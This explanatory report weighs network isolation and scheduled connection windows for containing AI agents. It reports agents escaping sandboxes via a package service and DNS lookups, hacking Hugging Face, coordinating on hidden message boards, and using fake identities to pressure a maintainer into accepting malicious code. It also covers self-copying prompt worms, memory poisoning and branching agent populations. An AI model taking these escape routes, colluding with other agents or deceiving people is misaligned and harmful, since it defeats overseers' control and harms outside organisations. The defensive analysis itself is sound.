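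The agents found eight flaws in one product that OpenAI had chosen, and they also found previously unknown flaws at Hugging Face, a separate company whose systems have to withstand attacks from the public internet. The flaws at Hugging Face make it harder to attribute the whole incident to OpenAI choosing a weak product.

OpenAI has an interest in emphasising the agents' abilities, because this makes the breach look less avoidable, but its own report supplies most of the evidence of its mistakes. The two explanations are compatible, since the agents' abilities explain how they got out and OpenAI's mistakes explain why they could do so repeatedly over several weeks. For an operator designing a new sandbox, it is safer to assume that a permitted service will fail, because nobody can know in advance how many undiscovered flaws it has.

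### When the internet was already open

Agents don't need to break through a service to reach the internet if the operator has already given them access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, deliberately gave agents internet access because they needed to download tools. It also wanted to measure what the models could do with the resources a human attacker would have.

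AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages on GitHub for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. GitHub served the same purpose as OpenAI's package service, except that these agents already had permission to use the internet.

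AISI's security team noticed unusual outbound traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It says that no agent escaped the sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. This matters for choosing a remedy, because stronger barriers against escape would not have changed the internet access the agents were allowed.

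Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations. All three incidents involved a test environment run by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), but a configuration error had left the environment connected. The earliest incidents took place in April. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.

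The law firm Lowenstein puts the number of affected Anthropic runs at six, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate of one in 12 is almost 2,000 times as high, but the two rates aren't a fair comparison of how dangerous the agents were, because AISI counted any action beyond the limits of the test, while Anthropic counted only break-ins. Anthropic's total number of runs also includes every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, whatever its task.

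Another incident at OpenAI, on 20 September, involved name lookups, which find the numerical address for a site's name. A program sends the name to a server called a resolver, which queries other servers on the internet if it doesn't have the address stored. The query and the reply can both carry small amounts of data, so an agent in a sandbox with no web access may still be able to exchange data with outside servers. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's filtering of name lookups and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the affected run.

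A DNS resolver is easy to leave off a list of permitted services because almost every program uses one without the user noticing. It belongs on the list because, like a package mirror, it contacts outside machines on the agent's behalf.

### Whether a scheduled link would have helped

The answers in this part are inferences from the published accounts, since nobody has rerun the incidents with different network controls.

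At OpenAI, limiting only the agents' link to the package service to a nightly window would probably have delayed the attack but not prevented it. The service would still have had its permanent internet connection, and a program left there could have kept working between windows. Tens of thousands of agents could also have attacked the service at once whenever the window opened.

Tying access to phases of work would have helped more. If OpenAI had installed all the packages before starting the agents and then closed the link, the agents could not have used the package service to get out. OpenAI would have had to keep the link closed from outside the virtual machine, because two agents gained control of the machine that contained their sandbox. Tasks that required new packages partway through would have failed unless OpenAI had supplied those packages in advance.

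Opening the service's own internet link only at scheduled times could have slowed the attack greatly. About 30 hours passed between the discovery of the Hugging Face credentials and the first command that agents ran on one of the company's machines. If the agents had needed the link for all 30 hours, opening it for ten minutes a night would have stretched the attack to about six months. The real delay would have been shorter, because while the link was closed, the agents could have kept reasoning and any program they had started on an outside machine could have kept running.

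Such a delay is useful only if staff respond to what they see. Ten minutes a night would have added up to nine hours of internet access between 26 May, when agents first got online through the service, and the alert on 19 July. Even without a schedule, OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents in that time.

AISI could have allowed internet access for downloading tools and cut it off before the agents started the challenge. This would probably have prevented all 19 actions, though it would have made the test less realistic. A short window of internet access every night would have been much less effective against the attempt to deceive a maintainer. People often take hours to answer a message, so an agent can carry on such a conversation with one connection a day.

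In Anthropic's case, scheduling network access would probably have made no difference, because the people running the tests thought there was no connection. Testing for a connection from inside the sandbox before each run would have been more likely to reveal the mistake.

Whether a schedule would have closed the route used in the September incident depends on what the schedule covers. If it blocks only web traffic, name lookups remain available at all hours. Shutting off all traffic between windows would have blocked name lookups too, but only until the next window.

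### Limiting the service as well as the agent

The most direct remedy is to restrict the service's own connections. The software company could let its package mirror contact only the registries it needs, and only to read from them. An agent that took over the mirror could then reach a few registries instead of the whole internet. The firewall that enforces this has to be outside the mirror.

The company could go further and divide the mirror into two machines. One downloads packages from the internet and sends them over a one-way link to the other, which stores them for the agent. If the agent takes control of the store, it still has no route to the internet, because nothing can travel back to the downloading machine. But the link doesn't keep out malicious packages, and it also prevents the agent from requesting a missing package, so staff have to decide in advance what to download.

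OpenAI is restructuring its research network along similar lines. It says technical controls now prohibit high-risk workloads from having "direct or transitive Internet access", where "transitive" means through other systems. Separate firewalls around the sandbox and the wider cluster are meant to prevent a single failure from letting an agent out. Further controls should stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

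High-risk workloads may still use a cached internet service if a specific task needs it. This service is presumably easier to defend than a general package manager, but an agent might still take it over, so its connections count towards the agent's indirect reach. The September incident took place less than four weeks after OpenAI published these plans, so closing one route evidently left at least one other open.

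Operators can also remove functions that agents don't need. An agent that installs packages has to download files, but it doesn't have to upload them, create folders, manage accounts or tell the service which outside address to contact. Before the July attack, OpenAI blocked the vulnerable functions it had found and restricted the types of request that agents could make, but agents found another way out within two days. It is safer to put a simple filter in front of the service and let through only one type of download request, though the code that handles downloads may also have flaws.

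Each sandbox also needs its own read-only password, so that agents can't use the service to leave files for one another and staff can tell which agent made a request. Even a read-only service may reveal what other agents are doing. Wijk and colleagues report that some agents first noticed the others because the package service's cache showed what the others had fetched. Giving every job a separate copy of the service prevents this but requires more storage and maintenance.

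The service's links can also have a timetable. Suppose the software company opens the link between the workspace and the mirror for ten minutes at 1 a.m., resets the mirror's programs at noon, and opens the mirror's internet link for ten minutes at 1 p.m. If the agent leaves a program on the mirror during the night, the reset removes it an hour before the internet link opens. Without the reset, the program could still use the internet, but for ten minutes a day instead of 24 hours.

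The two windows shouldn't overlap. If both links opened at 1 a.m., an agent in control of the mirror could exchange data directly with outside machines for ten minutes. With the windows 12 hours apart, a malicious package from the internet also can't reach the workspace for half a day. Staff can use that time to scan new packages and delete any that the registry has withdrawn.

A mirror receives far more data than it sends, so the company can also set a much lower limit on outbound traffic. If the mirror's requests add up to 50 megabytes a day, a limit of 100 megabytes leaves room for busy days. Even a thief who used the entire allowance would need 10,000 days to send out a one-terabyte AI model, though they could still send out a stolen password on the first day.

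The resolver needs its own restrictions. The company can configure it to answer only queries for names on the agent's allowlist, using a stored table of addresses, and to refuse all other queries without forwarding them. The agent's lookups then never leave the company's network, but staff have to update the table when a permitted site changes its address.

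## What an agent leaves behind when the link closes

Premise 5 is that closing the link ends the agent's influence on the far side. This is false if the agent uses a connection window to store or start something there that can keep having effects without the agent.

Suppose that during its nightly window, the agent can reach a project server that stores the software company's code, sends its email and runs its scheduled jobs. At 1:02 the agent saves a change to the code. It then emails a supplier, schedules a job for 4:00 and starts a second agent on the server. The link closes at 1:10. By 9:00, developers have built on the new code, the supplier has answered the email, the job has run, and the second agent has been working for almost eight hours.

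### Six things that outlast a window

Persistent state is anything an agent stores or starts that outlasts its current session. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) argues that this includes not just memory but also task lists, permissions, credentials, standing commitments and the conditions that trigger later actions.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats lasting permissions as a different kind of risk from lasting memory, because a scheduled agent may keep changing live systems after the rules or its own assumptions are out of date. A harmful note does nothing until an agent reads it and acts on it, but a scheduled job with a working password runs whether or not an agent reads it.

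An operator has three general ways to cut an agent off: close the link, reset the workspace to a clean copy, or withdraw the agent's credentials. The answers in the table depend on where each item is stored and what it needs to run.

| What the agent leaves | Does closing the link end it? | Does resetting the workspace end it? | Does withdrawing the credential end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code saved on the project server | No | No | No, but it prevents further changes |
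| A message already sent | No | No | No |
| A job scheduled on the server | No | No | Only if the job needs that credential when it runs |
| Another agent running on the server | No | No | Only if that agent depends on the same credential |
| Notes in a memory store | No | Only if the reset includes the store | No, but it may prevent further access |
| A request waiting for the link to reopen | No, it only delays the request | Only if the queue is in the workspace | Only if the recipient checks the credential on delivery |

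Most of these items need their own remedy. Staff can reverse a code change, but they also have to find every machine that has already installed it. They can delete a scheduled job or stop a second agent if they know it exists, but they can't take back an email that someone has read.

Closing the company's link wouldn't stop an agent that runs on someone else's computers. The security company Zenity Labs found a flaw in ChatGPT that could create such an agent when a victim clicked a malicious link, according to The Hacker News' *ChatGPT AgentForger Flaw Could Deploy Rogue Workspace Agents via a Phishing Link* (2026). The agent had the victim's existing access to email and other apps, and it ran on OpenAI's computers on a schedule, checking for new instructions from the attacker. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 8 June 2026. The Hacker News describes an hourly schedule, while The Decoder's *One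 tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports one run every five minutes. An agent created during the company's nightly window would run 23 times before the next window on the hourly schedule and 286 times on the five-minute one.

An agent's notes survive many resets because developers often use "reset" to mean something narrower than restoring a clean copy. A context reset, for example, erases only the text the model is working with. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a coding agent that became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The researchers reset its context every hour, which helped. Five minutes before each reset, a program prompted the agent to update its memory files, which the next session could read. Agents also leave files that people don't usually think of as memory. *Memorix* (2026) lists copies of files they have read, code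 changes, intermediate results and tool output, all of which later sessions frequently reread.

Queued requests are easy to overlook because nothing has happened yet. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats tool calls that are still awaiting a result as part of an agent's state. Suppose an agent asks at noon to publish a package, and its machine queues the request until the link opens at 1 a.m. If staff stop the agent at 5 p.m. but don't clear the queue, the package will still be published. Restoring a saved copy of the workspace after a crash may also bring back a request that staff had cancelled, if the copy includes the queue.

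### One agent's tools, counted from the inside

The coding agent in Takashita's inventory listed 143 tools in one session. 43 were visible at the start, and the other 100 appeared after the agent ran a search. The first 43 already covered all ten kinds of effect in the inventory.

Six of the ten kinds of effect survive a context reset: changing a code repository, changing an outside service, publishing, sending a message to a person, scheduling a future action and starting another agent. Of the 143 tools, 66 can produce these effects. Takashita singles out scheduling because it lets the agent arrange to run again. Someone who inspects the agent while it is idle sees no activity, even if it is scheduled to resume an hour later.

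Taking away the six tools meant for reaching the network removes none of the six lasting effects, because the inventory counts publishing tools separately, even though publishing online requires a network. Publishing tools may also run outside the agent's sandbox, as with the requests to connected services that Claude Code sends through Anthropic's servers. They would then keep working after the sandbox's own link closed. If all the tools' traffic had to cross one scheduled link, closing it would prevent new messages and publications but wouldn't undo earlier ones.

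An agent with a command line and an internet connection can leave a note on any website that accepts anonymous posts, and a later session can read it there. Takashita therefore goes too far in concluding that an operator can keep one session from affecting the next by blocking the six lasting effects without restricting the network.

Withholding credentials looks more useful than removing network tools. Five of the six lasting effects needed a credential that wasn't available from the command line, such as an account for sending messages. The agent could cause the sixth, a change to the repository, from the command line.

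The inventory comes from a single session. The agent classified the tools itself from their descriptions, and it couldn't see the permission system that may refuse individual calls. The list of surviving effects is a prediction, because Takashita didn't observe an actual reset. The list treats files in the sandbox as lasting only until the session ends. If an agent's workspace persists, as in *Is this machine playing?*, files would be a seventh lasting effect.

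### Agents that start other agents

An agent that can start others with the same tools may multiply much as a computer worm does. Takashita models this as a branching process, in which each member of a population has a random number of successors. Each agent makes b requests to start another, and the system approves each independently with probability p, so an agent has bp successors on average.

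If bp is 1 or less, the population eventually dies out. If bp is above 1, it may grow without limit, although it can still die out early by chance. The threshold is p = 1/b, which is an approval rate of 20 percent if each agent makes five requests.

| With five requests per agent | 10 percent approved | 30 percent approved |
|---|---|---|
| Average successors per agent | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Chance that the first agent has no successors | 59% | 17% |
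| Average size of the tenth generation of successors | 0.001 | 58 |
| Chance of growth without limit | 0% | 68% |

The last row comes from the chance q that the population dies out. For that to happen, each of the first agent's five requests must either fail or produce a successor whose own line dies out, so q is the smallest solution of q = (1 − p + pq)^5. With p = 0.3, q is about 0.32. With p = 0.1, q is 1, and the population averages two agents in total, including the first.

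An operator who refuses 70 percent of requests may still face a 68 percent chance of unlimited growth. Takashita says that refusals are unnecessary below the threshold and insufficient above it. The first claim is misleading, because refusals keep the approval rate below the threshold. If the system approved every request, each agent would have five successors.

The operator sets p but often has no control over b. If agents retry after refusals until each has made 20 requests, the threshold falls to 5 percent, and an approval rate of 10 percent produces two successors per agent. A limit on requests per agent prevents this. The model also assumes that approvals are independent, which isn't true if the system takes past refusals into account.

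A fixed cap on the total number of agent starts works even above the threshold, because once the cap is used up, the approval rate is zero whatever b is. In Takashita's simulation with an average of two successors, about 90 percent of populations reached 100,000 agents without a cap. None did with a cap of 4,096, since 4,096 starts can't produce 100,000 agents. But 4,096 agents could still do a great deal of harm, so a company whose jobs normally use six agents might choose a cap of ten.

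The cap has to cover the first agent and all its descendants together. If every new agent gets its own allowance of five, the population can keep growing. The count must also carry over from one night to the next and include scheduled restarts, or an agent could avoid the cap by waiting. Once the cap is reached, however, the system refuses useful agents too.

A connection schedule slows the growth of an agent population only if starting an agent requires the link. In Takashita's simulations, populations with an average of three successors per agent took a median of 11 generations to reach 100,000 agents. If each generation takes ten minutes and all the agents run on the far side of the link, they reach that size in less than two hours with the link closed. If each generation has to wait for a nightly window, it takes about 11 nights.

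### Text that copies itself between agents

Agents can also spread instructions to other agents already running. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated a prompt that copied itself between email assistants. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) explains that the assistants automatically stored incoming mail and drew on it when writing new messages, so they could copy text from an incoming email into an outgoing one.

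Researchers have since found similar weaknesses in commercial products. The security company Radware got hidden instructions into ChatGPT's long-term memory and found that such instructions could also spread, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. OpenAI fixed the problem in December 2025. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, reports that in June 2026 OpenAI found self-copying instructions while training GPT-5.6 to resist attacks. The instructions spread through email, files and Slack. OpenAI had seen them only in training environments and planned to use them to make later models more resistant.

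Memory matters because harmful text stored there can take effect later. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) describes three steps: an agent writes harmful text to a file, an agent reads it again later, and the reader then does something risky. In three open-source agent systems, Zha and Wang found 31 kinds of stored content that could carry such text. The systems reread some of these on a timer, so the instructions can take effect without another message from the attacker. A closed link doesn't prevent this if the file is already on the agent's side.

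Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, measured how well such text survives when agents forget everything else. They arranged agents in a chain, let them meet in pairs, and reset each agent's context after every session, so an instruction could persist only in the agent's files. When the instruction was in a file loaded automatically at the start of a session, the agent passed it on in 55 percent of attempts. The rate for other files was 17 percent, mostly because the agent never brought the instruction up.

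The researchers give a rule of thumb similar to the threshold for starting agents. If each meeting passes on the instruction with probability p, the instruction tends to spread when each agent meets more than 1/p others, which is about two at the higher rate and six at the lower one. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in the agents' instructions almost completely stopped the spread. Some models resisted without the warning, and the researchers found no very successful case on Moltbook, a real social network for agents.

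*Share-Borne AI Virus* tested assistants that couldn't contact each other. Each had a private memory and served one user, and they were connected only by the files their users exchanged. The researchers simulated 36 homes and workplaces with 3 to 12 assistants each and placed harmful instructions in one file. On average, the instructions entered the memories of 38 to 98 percent of the assistants, depending on the model. In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three such files, they reached 60 to 100 percent. Each assistant that picked up the instructions early passed them to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others.

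Even after an assistant's memory was reset, the next infected file could infect it again. In one large simulation, a single file went on infecting new readers for 41 time steps, and 22 of the 30 infections traced back to it.

A network allowlist that excluded the attacker's service would have weakened this attack. In the main experiments, infected assistants sent each new file to that service, which inserted a fresh copy of the instructions. Without access to it, the assistants would have to reproduce the instructions from memory, and the text deteriorates as they summarise and reword it.

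Neither the chain nor the file-sharing experiment gave agents a common memory. In another test by Papadopoulos and colleagues, six coding agents shared a sandbox, but the first infected agent could only send direct messages, so the results don't isolate the effect of shared files. An infection may well spread faster through a common store, since one harmful entry is available to every agent at once.

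OpenAI's agents left notes in a shared store when they built a message board in the package service. Eastland reports in *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face* that staff shut the board down, but agents later created another. Deleting the notes didn't help for long while agents could still write to the service.

### Inspection and reset between windows

An operator can bring premise 5 closer to true by holding the agent's output until a person or program has checked it. The agent writes its results to a holding area instead of sending them across the link. A controller outside the sandbox then has until the next connection window to release or delete them.

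| What the controller holds | Who or what checks it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | Automatic tests, then a developer who reads the changes | The controller deletes them with the workspace |
| Messages | A member of staff | Nobody sends them |
| Scheduled jobs and requests to start agents | The controller, using a list of permitted jobs and the cap on activations | The controller cancels them |
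| Notes for the next session | A program that accepts only certain fields, such as the task's status | The next session starts without them |
| Other requests waiting for the link | The controller, which compares them with the current task | They expire before the window opens |

After the checks, the controller resets the workspace to a clean copy and puts back only the approved items. The clean copy must date from before the agent started, since a later one may contain the same harmful files. The reset must finish before the next window opens.

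Zha and Wang propose defences against each of the three steps in their pattern. They seal configuration files so that agents can't edit them, keep free-form summaries out of trusted memory, and prevent agents from rereading files that contain text from an untrusted source. An agent that has to read outside material loses access to risky actions afterwards. They report that these measures stopped all the attacks they had demonstrated and still let agents do ordinary work.

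A language model that checks notes can be misled, just as Codex's second agent can, so it shouldn't have tools that could do harm. A simpler classifier may be enough for some attacks. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an existing classifier looked for instructions in memory that seemed to come from someone other than the user. It flagged every infected memory from the main attack and four of 24 harmless ones. However, the attack text was unusually easy to recognise, and a determined attacker would probably adapt it.

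Even a good check is likely to miss a harmful note eventually if an infected agent keeps writing them. If the check catches 95 percent of harmful notes and the agent writes one a day, there is about a 51 percent chance that at least one gets through within two weeks. The operator therefore also has to look for the source of the notes.

Discarding all persistent state would avoid these errors, but it would also discard the agent's work. A bug fix is useful only if it remains after the agent has stopped, and Takashita notes that the six lasting effects are also how the agent does its job. Developers generally try to save more state. When a session fails in *Forage V2* (2026), a system of cooperating agents, the controlling software first tries to recover usable work from the disk. If it can't, it gives a replacement agent a summary of what happened.

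The practical compromise is to keep results in a form that is easy to check. A developer can read a 40-line code change in a few minutes and discard the rest of the workspace. Checking the whole workspace, including thousands of installed files and the agent's own notes, could take longer than redoing the task.

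## What disconnection costs in updates, oversight and useful work

Checking an agent's output takes staff time, and a firewall that drops all traffic outside a connection window also blocks security fixes, alerts and instructions. Premise 6 is that the gain in safety outweighs these drawbacks.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) acknowledges some drawbacks of disconnection in a guide to isolating operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. It warns that isolated systems may miss security updates and become less visible from outside. Staff will also move more data on removable drives, and the machines that scan those drives may stop receiving updates too.

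### A security fix that just misses the window

Suppose the software company uses the forward order, in which the middle link opens at 2:00 and the production link at 3:00. At 2:15 on Tuesday morning, the maker of the company's web server software announces a serious flaw and publishes a fix. The mirror gets the fix at once by its separate route, but the test system can't collect it until 2:00 on Wednesday. The tests take 40 minutes, so the fix is ready for the production window at 3:00.

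| Links | Length of tests | Fix reaches production | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always open | 40 minutes | Tuesday, 2:55 | 40 minutes |
| Nightly, forward order | 40 minutes | Wednesday, 3:00 | 24 hours 45 minutes |
| Nightly, forward order | 3 hours | Thursday, 3:00 | 48 hours 45 minutes |
| Nightly, reversed order | Either | Thursday, 1:00 | 46 hours 45 minutes |

Whether these hours matter depends on who can reach the flaw. The production system serves customers over the internet all day, so attackers can exploit a flaw in its web server for the entire period, even while its links to the other segments are closed. If the flaw is in a program that accepts connections only from the test system, an attacker can use it only during a window. In the forward order, the attacker has ten minutes on Tuesday and the start of Wednesday's window, before the fix is in place. The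 delays that a schedule adds to fixes are therefore most dangerous for segments that also have a permanent connection to the outside.

Staff could open extra windows for an urgent fix. If they opened the middle link at 2:30 on Tuesday and the production link at 3:20, production would have the fix 65 minutes after the announcement. But an infection could also cross during the extra windows, and an attacker can label a malicious release as urgent. Ordinary updates can usually wait for the next scheduled window. For an urgent fix, staff can check the publisher's digital signature and let only that file through.

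### Stolen passwords and orders to stop

Staff also need to withdraw stolen credentials quickly. Suppose they cancel an administrator's stolen password at 9 a.m., but the production system checks logins against its own list of accounts, which it updates at 3 a.m. each day. The system will accept the stolen password for another 18 hours. If it checks every login with a central server across the link, nobody can log in while the link is closed, including the staff who need to repair it.

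Credentials that expire automatically help less than usual here. If the production system can renew them only in the nightly window, they must last at least 24 hours, so a thief who takes one just after renewal can use it for a day. The company could put a server in production that issues credentials lasting an hour, but staff would still need a way to report a theft to that server.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists dependencies that operators must remove before they isolate a system, including shared account directories, name lookups, certificates and time services. Losing the time service could undermine the connection schedule.

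A closed link can also leave an agent without supervision. Suppose the company runs an agent inside the production system to clean up customer records, and at 3:15 it starts deleting the wrong ones. If alerts and commands can cross only in the nightly window, staff can't stop the agent until the next window opens, 23 hours and 45 minutes later. At ten deletions a minute, it could delete 14,250 records by then. A program on the production side could stop the agent after 100 deletions, but such limits cover only problems that somebody foresaw.

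### A management link that never closes

The company can restore oversight with a separate management link. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises operators to manage network equipment over a separate physical network, from dedicated workstations, and to block remote access to the equipment from less trusted networks. Over a link like this, staff could read the production system's logs, cancel passwords and stop an agent at any hour.

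However, the management link is always open, which leaves a permanent route into a segment the company meant to isolate. Whoever controls that route may also be able to rewrite the firewall's timetable, so an agent that reached a management workstation could open every scheduled link in the company.

Separating the two directions reduces this risk. Logs can leave through a data diode, a one-way link enforced by hardware. An agent could still hide stolen data in the logs, so the company should limit their volume. At 10 kilobits per second, the diode would carry 108 megabytes a day, about 0.14 percent of what can be transferred during the nightly window. That is still more than enough for a list of passwords.

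The company could stop the agent with a switch that cuts power to the agent's machine. The switch carries no message that an attacker could tamper with. Cancelling a password requires a more complex message, and a second diode pointing inward wouldn't make that message safe. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies, explains that a diode guarantees only the direction in which data travels. It advises against pairing diodes for two-way connections if software on the protected side has to process untrusted content.

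### How agents perform under restrictions

Restrictions can also make an agent worse at its job. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 12 coding agents, each consisting of a model and the program that runs it. The researchers' employer, Accomplish AI, funded the study. The tasks were the 89 command-line jobs in Terminal-Bench 2.1, such as compiling programs and setting up servers. Each agent tried every task three times under each of three policies.

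| Policy | Rights on the machine | Internet access | Where the agent could save files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Administrator | Unrestricted | Anywhere |
| Non-root | Ordinary user | Unrestricted | Anywhere an ordinary user can |
| NIST-derived high | Ordinary user, with further limits | 205 listed domains | The workspace and a few other folders |

The researchers didn't tell the agents about the restrictions. An agent discovered them only when an action failed with an ordinary error message.

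Every agent solved fewer tasks and cost more to run under the strictest policy. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, from 82.0 to 74.9 percent, but its cost for one pass through the tasks rose from about $46 to $123. GPT-5.6 Luna's cost rose by only 16 percent, but its success rate fell from 71.9 to 53.9 percent. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points.

Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. Six required changes to protected folders, and one needed a file from Hugging Face, which wasn't on the allowlist. On the other 82 tasks, average success was 72.5 percent under the control policy, 66.9 percent without administrator rights and 65.1 percent under the strictest policy. Removing administrator rights, with the internet still fully open, accounted for about three quarters of the loss. The allowlist, the file restrictions and the further limits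 on rights together accounted for the remaining 1.8 points.

This suggests that a broad allowlist reduces agents' success only slightly, though it may make them more expensive. It is weaker evidence about a closed link, because the 205 allowed domains include GitHub and the main package registries. The standard solutions to 36 of the 89 tasks download something from the internet. An operator could supply those files in a set-up phase before closing the link, but the study didn't test this.

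When the system refused an action, agents rarely gave up. On the 82 tasks, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4 percent under the control policy to 2.7 percent under the strictest one. The share that ran out of time rose from 12.0 to 16.4 percent, and the share that ended with a wrong solution rose from 12.8 to 15.5 percent. Agents were especially persistent about the network. Runs with at least one network refusal averaged 10.5 of them, while runs with at least one refusal over administrator rights averaged 1.4 of those. In one task, agents needed a package for the statistics language R. The policy blocked the usual servers in 31 of 36 runs, and the agents then tried others until they found a permitted one that had the package.

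The researchers also ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest policy and read all 200 records. The model's median cost per run was roughly three times as high as under the control policy on both tasks. Its success rate stayed at 84 percent on one task and fell from 90 to 29 percent on the other. Almost all of the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from its source code or finding substitute data.

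Such persistence helps agents get work done but complicates containment. An agent that keeps trying new destinations after a refusal is presumably more likely to find a mistake in the allowlist than a program that stops at the first error, though Davidovich and colleagues measured how the restrictions affect performance, not how well they work as security.

An operator can partly predict these losses. On the 50 tasks where the standard solution still worked under the strictest policy, the agents' success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8 to 71.8 percent. On the 32 tasks where the researchers had to write a new solution, it fell from 70.3 to 54.5 percent. These exact figures may not apply to other work, since they come from one set of tasks with three attempts each. The software company could estimate its own losses by rerunning some finished jobs under a proposed timetable before imposing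 it on its agent.

Lower scores are a particular problem for evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.6 Luna only under the strictest policy would have missed a quarter of its successes. If a closed test similarly understates a model's ability to break into computers, the developer may release it with safeguards that are too weak. This is a reason to allow live access in some tests, as AISI did in those where agents acted against real people. Evaluators can make closed tests more accurate by putting tools and copies of websites in the sandbox beforehand, but they can't anticipate everything a capable agent would look for.

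### Official advice on industrial connections

Operators of power stations and factories have dealt with similar trade-offs for years. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), which covers such facilities, addresses security together with performance, reliability and safety, and has separate sections on remote access, patching and clock synchronisation.

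The UK agency and its partners go further and recommend "just-in-time access", opening a connection only when someone needs it and closing it afterwards. Connections should start from the industrial side. An outside supplier should connect to an intermediary in a separate segment, which relays the session to the equipment. Before adding any connection, the operator should record its purpose, the acceptable risk, the services it will depend on and the senior person responsible.

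NCSC also covers emergency access that bypasses the usual controls, and says any attempt to use it should trigger the security team's most serious alarm. The same rule would be sensible for the software company's extra windows. NCSC notes that staff sometimes switch off alerts during maintenance to avoid false alarms. If they did this during a scheduled link's window, they would have no alerts at the only time anything can cross.

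The guidance then describes three kinds of isolation plan. A site with few internal controls has to cut all its outside connections. A better-segmented site can cut off one supplier whose systems have been breached and keep the others connected. A site with data diodes can keep sending out readings and logs while all other connections are closed.

The NCSC says just-in-time access "significantly reduces the window of opportunity for attackers", but gives no measurements. The claim fits attacks that have a steady chance of succeeding throughout a connection better than attacks that need only a brief connection or can resume after an interruption. The NCSC describes its principles as goals, so an operator who falls short of them hasn't necessarily missed a minimum standard.

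The Australian guide, published in July 2026, is part of the CI Fortify initiative. According to the American Hospital Association (2026), the US agency CISA describes isolation under this initiative as disconnecting from business and outside networks so that essential services can continue. SecurityWeek reports that operators should be able to keep those services running for weeks or months.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends isolating systems in stages and deciding in advance what will trigger each one. In its example, a fictitious electricity company first disables access for remote workers, then remote access from its own offices. Next it cuts the links between its office and industrial networks, then the less important links to other industrial networks, and finally isolates itself completely. Operators should test the plan on all vital systems together, because a partial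 test can miss dependencies. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, a notice for water utilities, repeats the advice to keep a printed copy of the plan so that staff can read it when the network is down.

The guide describes isolation as "minimally effective" when it depends only on settings in network equipment, such as lists of permitted addresses. It accepts this kind of isolation only as a temporary step towards physical or cryptographic separation. A connection schedule enforced through those settings has the same weakness.

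### Closing on a timetable or after an alarm

*Guillotine*, a 2025 proposal by James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali, describes a system for containing AI models that could threaten humanity (abstract reproduced in Schneier 2025, *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*). It centres on a hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, which engineers would develop together with the hardware beneath it. If a model broke through the software and network barriers, a mechanical switch could physically disconnect the network cables. More drastically, operators could flood the data centre. The switch would work even if the model controlled the firewall, but someone or something would first have to recognise the danger and trigger it.

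In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asks whether the United States could shut down the internet at short notice to stop a dangerous AI that had spread around the world.

| Method | What the government would need | How the AI might continue |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that direct internet traffic | Control of nearly all the largest network providers, most of them probably outside the United States | Set up routes through smaller or private networks |
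| Stop name lookups | Control of the 12 organisations that run the root servers, nine of them based in the United States | Use stored names or numerical addresses |
| Disconnect cables and exchange points | Access to more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables | Use satellites and private connections |

Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. It would also disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control systems, and people would have to coordinate their response without the internet. At best, a shutdown would stop the AI from spreading or coordinating its copies, and people would still have to remove the existing ones. Vermeer concludes that the available tools are unlikely to be reliable and that governments should concentrate on prevention and advance planning. He deliberately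 leaves out local measures such as segmentation, which he thinks are probably essential. Disconnecting a few links is much easier for a company that owns both ends of them than shutting down the global internet is for a government.

For such a company, scheduled closure has the advantage of not depending on detecting an attack. Disconnection after an alarm requires little beyond equipment and drills until the company uses it. The two work well together. Suppose malicious software in the test system needs ten hours of contact on average to enter production. An alarm catches nine in ten attacks, and staff close the link or cancel the next window two hours after the attack begins. The remaining one in ten goes unnoticed all month. The table compares this slow attack with a fast worm that crosses as soon as it finds the link open.

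| Arrangement | Chance that the slow attack crosses within 30 days | Chance that the fast worm crosses within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent link, no alarm | Over 99% | 100% |
| Permanent link with alarm | 26% | 100% |
| Nightly window, no alarm | 39% | 100% |
| Nightly window with alarm | 4% | 18% |

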